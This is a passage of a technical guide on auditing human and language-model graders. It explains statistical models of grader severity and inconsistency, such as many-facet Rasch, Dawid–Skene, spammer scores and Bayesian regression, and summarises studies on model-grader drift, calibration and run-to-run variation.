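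Some teams will never have that many shared answers. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to assess model graders with sparse human labels, developed because experts in old programming languages such as COBOL are scarce. Such a team should record that a grader has too little overlap for a decision, instead of treating the absence of a flag as a pass. It can also have a second expert read the few answers where the scores differ most. Full marks for a program that doesn't run show that something went wrong, even if the team has fewer than 100 shared answers.

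## Separating strict graders from inconsistent ones with statistical models

In the five-grader example, adding one point to each of D's accuracy scores reproduces A's scores exactly. D's scores therefore hold the same information about the answers as A's, and a team that knows the size of the gap can correct for it. No constant can correct E's scores, because E disagrees with the others about which answers are better. Arithmetic can't recover the scores E would have given with more care or a better understanding of the scale, so the team can only rely on E's scores less or ask E what happened.

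In a real benchmark, the gap is harder to see because graders score different answers alongside different peers. A grader can look strict because they received weak answers or because their peers were lenient. Several statistical models deal with this by estimating answer quality and grader habits together.

### The many-facet Rasch model

John Michael Linacre set out the many-facet Rasch model in 1989, and it is now widely used for exams that people mark. It predicts how likely a grader is to give one score instead of the score just below it:

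$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

Here $P_{nijk}$ is the probability that grader $j$ gives answer $n$ a score of $k$ on dimension $i$. The four terms on the right share one scale, measured in log-odds units, or logits:

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the answer.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the dimension, which is higher if good scores on it are rare.
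- $\rho_j$ is the severity of the grader.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold between scores $k-1$ and $k$, or how hard that step of the scale is to climb.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the dimension has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a grader of average severity (0), the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 0.5, so when the grader gives one of those two scores, it is a 4 about 62% of the time. For a grader with a severity of 1.0, the log-odds are -0.5, and that share falls to about 38%.

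A grader's severity lowers the odds of the higher score by the same factor at each step of the scale, but its effect in points shrinks near the ends. If A had given an answer a 1, the lowest score, D could not have scored it lower, however strict D is. Adding a constant to a strict grader's scores doesn't account for this.

The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by Thomas Eckes, applies the model to 18 raters who marked essays in a German language exam. Despite extensive training, the raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the range of the candidates' proficiency. Raw averages were a poor guide to who was strict. Rater 10 and Rater 14 had almost the same average, 3.48 and 3.45, but after the model adjusted for the essays each had marked, their averages were 3.94 and 3.15, so Rater 10 was lenient and Rater 14 severe.

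#### What the fit statistics measure

The model has no term for inconsistency. The auditor finds it by comparing the grader's actual scores with those the model expects. If $x$ is the score, $e$ the expected score and $w$ the variance the model predicts around it, the standardized residual is

$$z = \frac{x - e}{\sqrt{w}}$$

If the model expects 4.0 with a variance of 0.64 and the grader gives a 2, the residual is -2.5. A residual beyond 2 in either direction should occur less than 5% of the time. Two statistics summarize a grader's residuals:

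$$\text{Outfit}_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum z^2 \qquad \text{Infit}_j = \frac{\sum w z^2}{\sum w}$$

The sums cover all $N_j$ scores from grader $j$. A few highly unexpected scores from an otherwise reliable grader can raise outfit sharply, while infit responds more to a steady accumulation of unexpected scores. Both have an expected value of 1. Linacre suggests accepting values between 0.5 and 1.5, and other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

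In the Council of Europe data, Rater 09 and Rater 15 had the same severity, 1.21 logits, but their infit values were 0.81 and 1.39, and only Rater 15 exceeds the narrower limit. Rater 16 was the strictest, at 2.40 logits, but applied that standard consistently, with an infit of 0.93. Eckes would let raters keep their own levels of severity as long as they apply them consistently.

Values well below 1 mean that the grader is too predictable. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, Linacre's help page for a program that fits the model, lists two likely causes. The grader may habitually stay in the middle of the scale, or may play safe by trying to guess what colleagues will give. Peer MAE would rank a grader who guesses colleagues' scores among the best on the panel.

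The help page also describes a way to find graders whose scores are unrelated to the answers. The auditor refits the model with every answer fixed at the same quality. The graders whose scores best fit this version are the most likely to be ignoring the answers.

Fit statistics are relative to the panel. The infit values of the 18 essay raters average 1.00, and they would average about that on a much less consistent panel too, because the model adjusts its unit of measurement to the overall noise. An infit of 1.0 therefore means that a grader is about as consistent as the others, who may all be inconsistent.

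Misfit can also arise because the model assumes that each answer has a single level of quality and that dimensions differ only in difficulty. A fluent but false answer breaks this assumption, so a grader who correctly gives it a 5 for clarity and a 1 for accuracy will look inconsistent. When such answers are common, fitting each dimension separately is safer.

#### Why graders need shared answers

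The model can compare two graders only if a chain of shared answers connects them. Suppose graders 1 and 2 score one batch of answers, graders 3 and 4 score another, and no answer is in both. If graders 1 and 2 give lower scores, they may be stricter or their batch may be worse. The data can't show which is true, however many answers the batches contain.

A small overlap in the candidates that raters mark can be enough to link them. Eckes shows that four raters can mark ten candidates with 13 markings instead of 40 if all four mark one candidate and divide up the other nine. In the essay data, Rater 06 linked the other 17 raters by re-marking two essays from each. Without Rater 06, the panel would have split into three groups that the model could not compare.

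Raters linked by only one shared candidate can still be compared, but a single odd mark then changes a rater's estimated severity relative to everyone else. Having the whole panel score the same block of answers links the raters much more reliably.

### The reanalysis of OpenAI's summary scores

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used this model in their February 2026 reanalysis of OpenAI's summary data, which contained 6,312 ratings of accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality.

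Two raters had scored the same summary in only 371 cases. In those cases, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for accuracy. Even on accuracy, 22.6% of the paired scores were more than one point apart.

The researchers used the version of the model that gives each rater their own thresholds, to detect raters who avoid the ends of the scale. This habit pushes the lowest and highest thresholds apart. The analysis correctly treats a large standard deviation of the thresholds as the warning sign, although one sentence in the paper links the habit to closely spaced thresholds.

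Most raters had severities near zero. Raters 02, 06 and 08 were consistently lenient, and Raters 04, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10, the aberrant rater in the plot mentioned earlier, also had very widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources. The researchers concluded that Rater 10 needed a closer look, though they did not use a formal rule to decide this.

For routine use, they suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on either the severity or the centrality index. On a panel of 15, this flags the highest and lowest rater on each index.

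The adjustment described earlier moved two models trained on human feedback ahead of T5. To see how much the rater terms contributed, the researchers also fitted a Rasch-type model without them. In that fit, the larger feedback model rose only from third to second among the models, behind T5. Both feedback models moved ahead of T5 once the researchers added rater severity and individual rater thresholds.

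Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to the larger feedback model having been scored by raters, including Rater 10, who were severe and stayed near the middle of the scale. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so every source should have had a similar mix of raters, and correcting for severity should have changed little.

The separate fits offer another explanation. The researchers tried to include the source as a term in one joint model, but the data could not support it, so they fitted the model 19 times, each with its own zero point. As with unconnected graders, if one source's raters were stricter than average as a group, its fit would not show this, and part of the gap between two sources could reflect the zero points instead of the summaries.

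The separate fits also had little data. The 6,312 ratings amount to about 22 for each combination of rater and source, from which the model had to estimate one severity and six thresholds. Raters rarely used the low scores, so the model had almost no data for some thresholds. The researchers call the work a proof of concept. The evidence against Rater 10 is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking, because the same pattern appeared in many of the fits. The ranking needs confirmation from a design with more double rating.

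### Graders who choose between categories

A severity term makes little sense when graders choose between labels that have no order, such as types of error. Dawid and Skene published a model for this case in 1979 and used it to combine conflicting information in patients' records. The model gives each grader a table of error rates, which lists the probability that the grader chooses label $k$ when the true label is $c$.

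Nobody knows the true labels, so the model estimates them along with the error rates. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, set out the procedure for yes-or-no labels:

1. Start with the votes. If three of four graders said yes, treat the answer as 75% likely to be a yes.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each grader says yes to a true yes (sensitivity) and no to a true no (specificity), and how common a true yes is.
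3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of a yes for each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

The third step can overturn a majority. Let $p$ be the share of answers whose true label is yes, $a$ the probability of the observed votes if the truth is yes, and $b$ their probability if it is no. The probability of a yes is then

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

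Suppose the correct grade is yes for half of all answers. One grader with a sensitivity and specificity of .9 marks an answer yes, and two graders with .6 for both mark it no. Then $a$, the probability of these three grades if the correct grade is yes, is .9 × .4 × .4, or .144, and $b$, their probability if the correct grade is no, is .1 × .6 × .6, or .036. The probability that the correct grade is yes is .144 / (.144 + .036), or 80%, although most of the graders marked the answer no.

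Multiplying the graders' probabilities is valid only if the graders make errors independently. If two graders share a bias, the model still counts their scores as separate evidence and becomes overconfident in whatever they agree on.

The model also treats all answers with the same true label as equally difficult. This widely used model failed the check by Han and colleagues on dental X-rays and sentence pairs. They also point out that the data often fit two opposite solutions, one in which most graders are right and another in which every label is reversed and the graders are reliably wrong. They rule out the second by requiring each grader's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which works well if no grader has really reversed the labels.

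An auditor can apply the Dawid–Skene model to scores from 1 to 5 by treating each score as a category. The model's table of error rates for each grader can describe patterns that a single severity estimate cannot, such as being strict about good answers and lenient about bad ones. However, the model ignores the order of the scores, and it requires far more data than a single severity estimate because it has 20 separate probabilities for each grader.

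#### The spammer score

Raykar and Yu reduce a grader's error rates to one number. They define a spammer as someone whose labels don't depend on the truth, perhaps because they never looked at the item or didn't understand the criteria. For yes-or-no labels, the score is

$$S = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2$$

A perfect grader scores 1 and a spammer scores 0. A grader with a sensitivity of .9 and a specificity of .2 says yes to 90% of the answers whose true label is yes and 80% of those whose true label is no, which gives it a score of .01. If an answer had a 50% chance of being a true yes, a yes from this grader would raise that chance to only 53%. But if 90% of the benchmark's answers were true yeses, the grader would be right 83% of the time and would seem acceptable in an audit of accuracy.

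A grader with .1 for both sensitivity and specificity scores .64, despite being wrong nine times in ten. A yes from this grader lowers the probability of a true yes from 50% to 10%, as much as a no from a grader who is right nine times in ten would. Inverting the grader's labels makes them useful. On a benchmark, the most likely cause is that the grader answers "yes, the response is fine" to a criterion that asks whether the response contains an error.

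Squaring removes the sign, so a grader with sensitivity and specificity of .9 gets the same score as a grader with .1 for both. The auditor has to check whether a grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1 before using that grader's labels.

For $C$ categories, let $\alpha_{ck}$ be the probability that the grader chooses label $k$ when the truth is $c$. The score compares every pair of rows in the table:

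$$S = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c<c'}\sum_k (\alpha_{ck} - \alpha_{c'k})^2$$

If all the rows are the same, the grader's labels don't depend on the truth and $S$ is 0. Severity barely affects $S$. For example, a grader like D, who gives a 1 to answers that deserve a 1 and scores all others one point too low, has an $S$ of .90.

Raykar and Yu used the score in an algorithm that repeatedly removes spammers and re-estimates the labels from the remaining annotators. The algorithm was at least as accurate as earlier methods while using far fewer annotators.

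### Subtracting bias and weighting by consistency

Video researchers wanted a method that would keep every viewer, measure both habits and need no cut-offs. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, proposed the one that is now in ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), the recommendation better known as P.910. They write viewer $i$'s score for clip $j$ as

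$$u_{ij} = \psi_j + \Delta_i + \upsilon_i X$$

Here $\psi_j$ is the clip's quality, $\Delta_i$ is the viewer's bias, $\upsilon_i$ is the viewer's inconsistency, and $X$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The biases must average zero across the panel, because no one could tell from the scores if all the viewers were too generous. Rasch analyses usually fix the average severity at zero for the same reason.

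The calculation starts from each clip's mean score. A viewer's bias is their average distance from those means, and their inconsistency is the standard deviation of what remains after subtracting the bias. The method then re-estimates each clip's quality as a weighted average of the bias-free scores:

$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i \upsilon_i^{-2}\,(u_{ij} - \Delta_i)}{\sum_i \upsilon_i^{-2}}$$

A viewer who is twice as inconsistent as another gets a quarter of the weight. The steps repeat until the quality estimates settle. One round of these steps on the accuracy scores in the five-grader example gives these results.

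| Grader | Bias | Inconsistency | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | 0.42 | 22% |
| B | 0.0 | 0.31 | 40% |
| C | +0.4 | 0.51 | 15% |
| D | -0.8 | 0.42 | 22% |
| E | +0.2 | 1.39 | 2% |

D has by far the largest bias but is as consistent as A, so the two get the same weight. E's bias is unremarkable, but E is so inconsistent that E's weight is almost zero. On plain averages, answer 5 beats answer 2 by only 0.2 points, 3.4 to 3.2, because E gave answer 5 a 2 and answer 2 a 5. After one round, answer 5 has a score of 3.8 and answer 2 has 2.9.

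With so few answers, the calculation should stop there. Further rounds would give A and D nearly all the weight, because their scores are identical once their biases are removed and the method treats agreement as consistency.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a Netflix dataset in which a software fault had shuffled four viewers' scores among the clips. The older screening rule, BT.500, rejected only three of these viewers, because the fourth's extreme scores were too unevenly split between high and low to meet its second condition. The new method estimated very high inconsistency for all four. Across 22 public datasets, it fitted the scores better than plain averaging, BT.500 or simple bias removal.

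The method also handled viewers who were careless for only part of a session. When Li and colleagues shuffled a growing share of ten viewers' scores, the method's error in the final results soon levelled off, while the other methods' errors kept growing. They measured error against each method's own results on the unshuffled data, so the test shows stability more than accuracy.

Describing graders only by their bias and inconsistency misses some habits. A grader who always gives the worst answers a 2, the best a 4 and the rest a 3 is predictable, but the method would classify them as inconsistent because their bias changes with the quality of the answer. *CrowdRMLE* (Fotio Tiotsop, Servetti and Masala, 2026) similarly criticizes such methods for failing to capture how people interpret each point on the scale. A Rasch model with a separate set of thresholds for each grader handles such graders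 better.

### The AI Security Institute's Bayesian regression

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, brought these ideas together for people who evaluate language models. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they recommend a regression that estimates the performance of the models and the habits of the graders at once. In its basic form, each score depends on a hidden quantity

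$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}}$$

and a set of cutpoints divides the range of $\phi$ into the scores on the scale. This is close to a Rasch model in which leniency has replaced severity. The analyst can add terms for the question, the length of the answer, or a grader's preference for one model's answers.

The Bayesian approach gives a range of plausible values for every effect instead of a single estimate. It also uses other graders' scores to inform each grader's estimate. The regression puts human graders in one group and model graders in another, and pulls each grader's estimate towards its group's average, most strongly for graders with few scores.

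Suppose graders' true severities vary by 0.3 points around their group's average, and single scores vary by 0.9 points around a grader's typical score. If a grader appears one point stricter than the group, the model would estimate the difference at about 0.5 points based on ten answers, but nearly one point based on 500. This adjustment protects new graders from being flagged because of a handful of scores.

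Dubois and colleagues also recommend deciding how small a difference between two graders must be to not matter. A common choice is -0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. If all plausible values for the difference fall inside that range, the analyst can treat the graders as equivalent.

Their most useful idea for an audit is to recalculate agreement after removing the average differences between graders. In their example, Krippendorff's alpha rose substantially from below zero after this adjustment, so most of the disagreement came from some graders scoring consistently higher than others. All of their examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how often real graders differ in this way.

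The same check works on the five graders' accuracy scores, using plain averages instead of a regression. Adjusting the scores so that every grader has the same average raises alpha only from 0.30 to 0.38, because most of the disagreement comes from E's inconsistency. Without E, the same adjustment raises alpha from 0.73 to 0.93, so most of the disagreement among the other four comes from differences in severity.

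The basic regression has no term for an individual grader's inconsistency. E's average is close to the panel's, so the regression would estimate a small effect for E and would not flag E as unusual. To find graders like E, an analyst has to examine the residuals or add a noise term for each grader.

### When a simple offset is enough

The methods differ mainly in what they estimate about a grader and what they take for granted.

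| Method | Suitable scores | Estimates for each grader | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple offset | Numerical | One constant | The gap is the same at every level of quality |
| Many-facet Rasch | Ordered | Severity, fit and, if wanted, thresholds | Each answer has one underlying quality, and shared answers connect all graders |
| Dawid–Skene | Categories | A table of error rates | Errors are independent, and answers with the same true label are equally difficult |
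| Bias and consistency weighting | Numerical | Bias and inconsistency | Bias is the same at every level of quality, and noise is the same for every answer |
| Bayesian regression | Ordered or paired | An average effect with its uncertainty | The analyst has included the terms that matter |

When every grader has scored the same answers, simple subtraction gives nearly the same estimates of severity as more elaborate methods. Zhu, Ak and colleagues compared several methods on two video datasets in *ZREC*. The biases estimated by subtraction and by the consistency-weighted method had a correlation of .9999 on both datasets, though weighting made the confidence intervals of the final scores about 10% shorter. An auditor who only needs to know which graders are strict can therefore use the signed mean difference, but should use a joint model when graders have scored different answers with different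 peers.

A grader's offset should also be roughly constant across good and bad answers. The auditor can check this by comparing the grader's gap from its peers on the answers they scored highest with the gap on those they scored lowest. In OpenAI's summary data, where many scores were 7s, a lenient rater and a strict one could both give the best summaries a 7, the top score, and differ only on the flawed ones. A constant correction would then lower the lenient rater's deserved 7s as well as the undeserved ones.

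Subtracting an offset helps only if the scores left behind are about as consistent as everyone else's. D passes this test and E fails it. The offset also needs enough answers behind it. Li and colleagues give its 95% confidence interval as

$$\Delta_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{\upsilon_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of answers the grader has scored. With an inconsistency of 0.9 points, the margin is about 0.39 points for 20 answers and 0.18 for 100. A team that corrected a gap of 0.3 points after 20 answers could easily be adding an error to the scores of a grader who had none.

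## Auditing model graders

Statistical models of severity mostly make up for missing scores, because people can grade only so many answers. A team that uses model graders can instead collect those scores by having every model grade every answer several times. The team can then measure severity, run-to-run variation and the effect of a new version directly. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 audit of essay grading, one researcher collected 110,571 model responses for about $460.

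Model graders are also easier to correct than people. A team can reword the instructions, ask for a score on each dimension separately or switch models, and test the change the same day. But the company hosting a model can update or withdraw it without notice, and the team may find out only when scores look odd.

### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

The researcher registered the essay audit's hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. They marked five competencies, for a total between 0 and 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked each essay. Every model scored every essay at least three times.

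On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a range of 219 points. The human scores came from unnamed evaluators on practice websites, so they aren't enough to determine which model applied the right standard. The range doesn't depend on the human scores, because both models scored the same essays.

Trained human raters differed far less in severity. The two ASAP raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will usually have a wider range than two, but when the researcher compared standard deviations, the models' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

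The 12 correlations with human scores, all between .47 and .56, did not reveal this. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of .53, although Sonnet scored the essays 149 points lower on average.

A model's severity also depended on the instructions. When the researcher paraphrased the rubric, the models' order from strict to lenient stayed almost the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of .89) but changed a lot in English (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some models' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A team therefore can't use a model's severity on one rubric to correct its scores on another.

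#### Calibration on anchor essays

A team measures and corrects a grader using anchors, which are answers with trusted human scores. The researcher tested several corrections on ENEM essays that had not been used to estimate them.

| Correction | Average error (root mean squared, in points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant offset, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Constant offset, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Constant offset, 100 anchors | 160 |
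| Linear correction, 100 anchors | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of scores, 100 anchors | 178 |

The human scores had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 180 points. Giving every essay the average human score would therefore have produced an error of about 180, which is less than the models' average error before calibration. The smallest error any linear correction can achieve is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

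where $r$ is the grader's correlation with the human scores. With a typical $r$ of .51, the limit is about 155 points, so the linear correction had already removed nearly everything it could. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays and from noise in the human scores.

Calibration helped most with pass/fail decisions. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores by an offset calculated from 100 anchor essays cut that to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed on the model's score after failing on the human one. Because about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, the researcher concluded that none of the models should make these decisions alone.

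#### Null results and a reversed finding

The researcher expected correcting for severity to change which models agreed best with people. To test this, they estimated each model's offsets on half of the essays, subtracted them from its scores on the other half, and ranked the models again by quadratic weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of models changed places, but the largest change in kappa was .029, and random corrections could produce changes of up to .107. The test would have missed smaller real effects. It also ranked only the graders, so it doesn't show whether severity affects the ranking of whoever wrote the answers.

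In four of five comparisons, new versions changed kappa as well as severity, contrary to another hypothesis that only severity would change and teams would not notice. Correlation was much less sensitive. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, kappa fell from .36 to .25 while the correlation with human scores rose from .51 to .53, so a team tracking only correlation would have seen a slight improvement.

Repeated grading did not make the models as accurate as a second trained person either. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model was further from the human scores than the two human raters were from each other.

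The halo result reversed when the models scored the same traits as the people. In the registered comparison, the models had scored Portuguese competencies and the people had scored English traits. After the researcher accounted for essay quality, the models' scores for separate competencies had an average correlation of .26, against .15 for people, which narrowly met the criterion for excess halo. On the same traits, the models' median correlations were .19 and .37 on the two sets of essays, and the human raters' were between .36 and .59.

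The human figures had been between .00 and .26 when the researcher analysed the people alone, so the measure depends heavily on which other graders are included. The researcher considers the question open. Scoring each competency in a separate request reduced median halo from .31 to .16 among six inexpensive models.

### Version changes

The essay audit compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed by more than chance would explain in every pair.

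| Change | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | -133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | -19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | -71 |

Newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient, even within one company. A benchmark that graded one model's answers with Sonnet 4.5 and another's with Sonnet 4.6 could score the second model too low by 13% of the scale.

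When a new batch of answers scores badly, the answers may be worse or the grader may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates these explanations with anchors, a fixed set of answers with fixed human scores. Because the anchors don't change, a lasting shift in the grader's scores for them must come from the grader.

Few anchors are needed to detect a large change. The researcher behind the essay audit simulated a monitor that scores the same 20 essays with both versions and applies a paired t-test. It detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point Opus shift required about 100 essays. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$ at the 5% level, the number of anchors needed is roughly

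$$m = 7.8\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation, across anchors, of the difference between the two versions' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, a team that wants to detect a shift of 0.2 points when $s$ is 0.5 needs about 49 anchors.

The researcher also had every model rescore 12 fixed essays during the study to check that the hosting company had not changed the model. The one problem this caught was that the platform had withdrawn Sonnet 4, which failed to score any of the 12. A withdrawal is easy to notice, so the study doesn't show how well the check would catch a subtle change in scoring. Ayyagari (2026) had to abandon a comparison of two Gemini versions in *Pinned and Still Unstable* because the platform retired the older one during that study.

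All the models in the essay audit ran on a hosted platform, so changes in the hosting software could have contributed to the shifts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) ruled this out by using open models with fixed weights. It compared older and newer versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral on 348 machine learning research proposals and found three kinds of change that call for different responses.

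- **The level moves.** Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Zhang and Yang recommend calibration for this kind of change.
- **The order changes.** If the new version prefers different answers, no correction to the old scores can reproduce its ranking. The team has to grade the old answers again.
- **The scores stop distinguishing answers.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, and the defects it listed still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. The team should not use such a version unless different instructions fix the problem.

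An auditor who looked only at the average score would have called the new Mistral more lenient and subtracted a constant, which would have been useless. An update can also change both the level and the ranking of a grader's scores. Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen change as mainly a shift in level, yet 37% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. Some of that turnover is ordinary variation between runs, but calibrating the average would not restore the old selection.

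They propose diagnosing the change with about 200 requests on anchors. They settled the diagnostic rule's thresholds after seeing much of the data, so it needs more testing, although it also gave sensible results on two later pairs of models. Their Gemma results show why the choice of anchors matters. They had chosen half of the anchors for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. The newer Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the other proposals, a difference that could be chance.

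### Nine models on a hate-speech scale

A model's severity can also differ between dimensions. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models rate social media comments on a ten-item questionnaire that more than 11,000 people had already used. The items range from how respectful a comment is to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol placed the models on the human scale with the many-facet Rasch model.

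All nine models gave higher hatefulness ratings than the median person. In a Rasch model, raters who give higher ratings are called lenient and have lower severities. The models' severities ranged from -0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to -1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. For the same comment and item, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's.

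These overall figures combine opposite tendencies on different items. Relative to their own averages, all nine models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but most were reluctant to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For example, about 88% of both people and models agreed that one comment about disabled people was violent, but 75% of the people considered it genocidal, compared with one of the nine models. Subtracting a single offset from all of a model's scores would make its scores on some of these items worse.

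Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether the models used the rating scale as intended. Each step up the scale should have a higher threshold of hatefulness than the step before. If the threshold for moving from 3 to 4 is higher than the one for moving from 4 to 5, then 4 is never the most likely rating, and the scale effectively has fewer points. On the items about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were badly out of order.

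Agreement statistics did not reveal this problem. Krippendorff's alpha among the models was .76 for violence and .72 for dehumanization, because graders that treat a five-point scale as a yes-or-no question can still agree closely. The scale may be the cause, since the questionnaire's creators had already reduced the genocide item to two categories after people's ratings showed the same problem. A benchmark team that finds disordered thresholds should merge the affected score categories or rewrite their descriptions before blaming a grader.

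### When model graders are nearly interchangeable

Other studies found only small differences between model graders. In Lin's exam experiment, the identity of the grader explained 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% in the essay audit. The graders' average scores ranged from 86.2% to 88.9% of full marks. Six further configurations, using more expensive models, gave similar scores.

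For *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had three leading models make the same 1,306 yes-or-no rubric judgments. Cohen's kappa was .84 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, .75 between Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6, and .74 between Opus and GPT-5.4. In a separate test of 200 judgments, three models each had a kappa with people between .78 and .88.

The essay audit also used a rubric, so having one can't explain the contrast. The rubric's contents probably matter more. When Lin removed the scoring criteria from 12 questions but kept any official answers, reliability (the share of variation that reflects real differences between answers) stayed at .88. Removing the official answers as well cut reliability to .63 and raised scores by 7% of full marks. Graders can all check a response against the same official answer, but a student essay has no correct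 version to check against.

The form of the question probably matters too. Each SWE Atlas rubric item checks whether a solution does one specific thing, and SWE Atlas removed items that at least two of three experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The essay graders chose among six levels for each competency, which leaves more room for them to differ in severity. Graders can still disagree on specific criteria, as the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Autorubric experiments showed.

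Lin's six grader configurations were also less varied than they appear, because they were only two models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort. A panel of 12 models from four companies would probably have disagreed more. On the six questions without a published rubric, most of them essays, the highest and lowest scores for an answer still differed by only 8% of full marks on average, so detailed rubrics don't explain all of the agreement.

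Most of the answers were good, which left little room for a lenient grader to score them higher than a strict one. On the essays, the six writers' average scores differed by at most 4% of full marks, whatever guidance the graders had. No person marked Lin's essays, so it is unclear whether the essays were equally good or the graders could not tell them apart.

The essay audit also limited each grader's response to 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring. Nobody has tested how much this contributed to the spread in severity. Until someone varies these conditions separately, a team can reasonably expect graders to differ little when it has official answers or clear yes-or-no criteria, and to differ a lot when they judge quality on a scale.

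Even small differences can matter if the scoring rule magnifies them. A solution passes SWE Atlas only if it meets every mandatory criterion, so one changed verdict can turn a pass into a fail.

### Repeated runs

A team can measure a model grader's inconsistency by repeating the same request in new sessions, because the model does not remember its earlier scores, as a person grading an answer again might.

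How consistently a grader repeats its own verdicts varies widely between models. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on the same material. When the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same model was .33 for Llama 3.1, .63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and .79 for Qwen 3. When they compared two conversations, even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5, grading with SWE Atlas's yes-or-no criteria, gave the same verdict across five runs on 99.2% of 510 items.

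Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always remove the variation in a grader's verdicts. Ayyagari tested four hosted models at that setting without changing their versions. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects that the changes come from the way cloud services process requests in batches, but did not test this.

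The effect on rankings depended on the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts, but its top models were the same in all ten runs. For the two Sonnet graders, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and results from more than one grader.

The most common verdict across several runs is more stable than a single verdict. If a model gives the same verdict 75% of the time, a majority vote of nine runs will match that verdict 95% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took an average of 11 runs to be 95% certain of the result of 50 runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that majority votes also improved accuracy slightly. Qwen's accuracy rose from 79.4% for a typical single run to 80.6% for a vote of three, whereas turning off random sampling lowered it to 79.2%.

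Averaging more runs does not correct for a grader's severity. In the essay audit, variation between runs accounted for 7.8% of the total variation in scores, severity for 16.7%, and models' stable disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%. Averaging three runs would cut the variation between runs to about 2.6% of the original total and leave the other two unchanged. A team should therefore repeat runs only until the noise is small enough for its purpose and spend the rest of its budget on human-scored anchors.

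### Unreadable and missing verdicts

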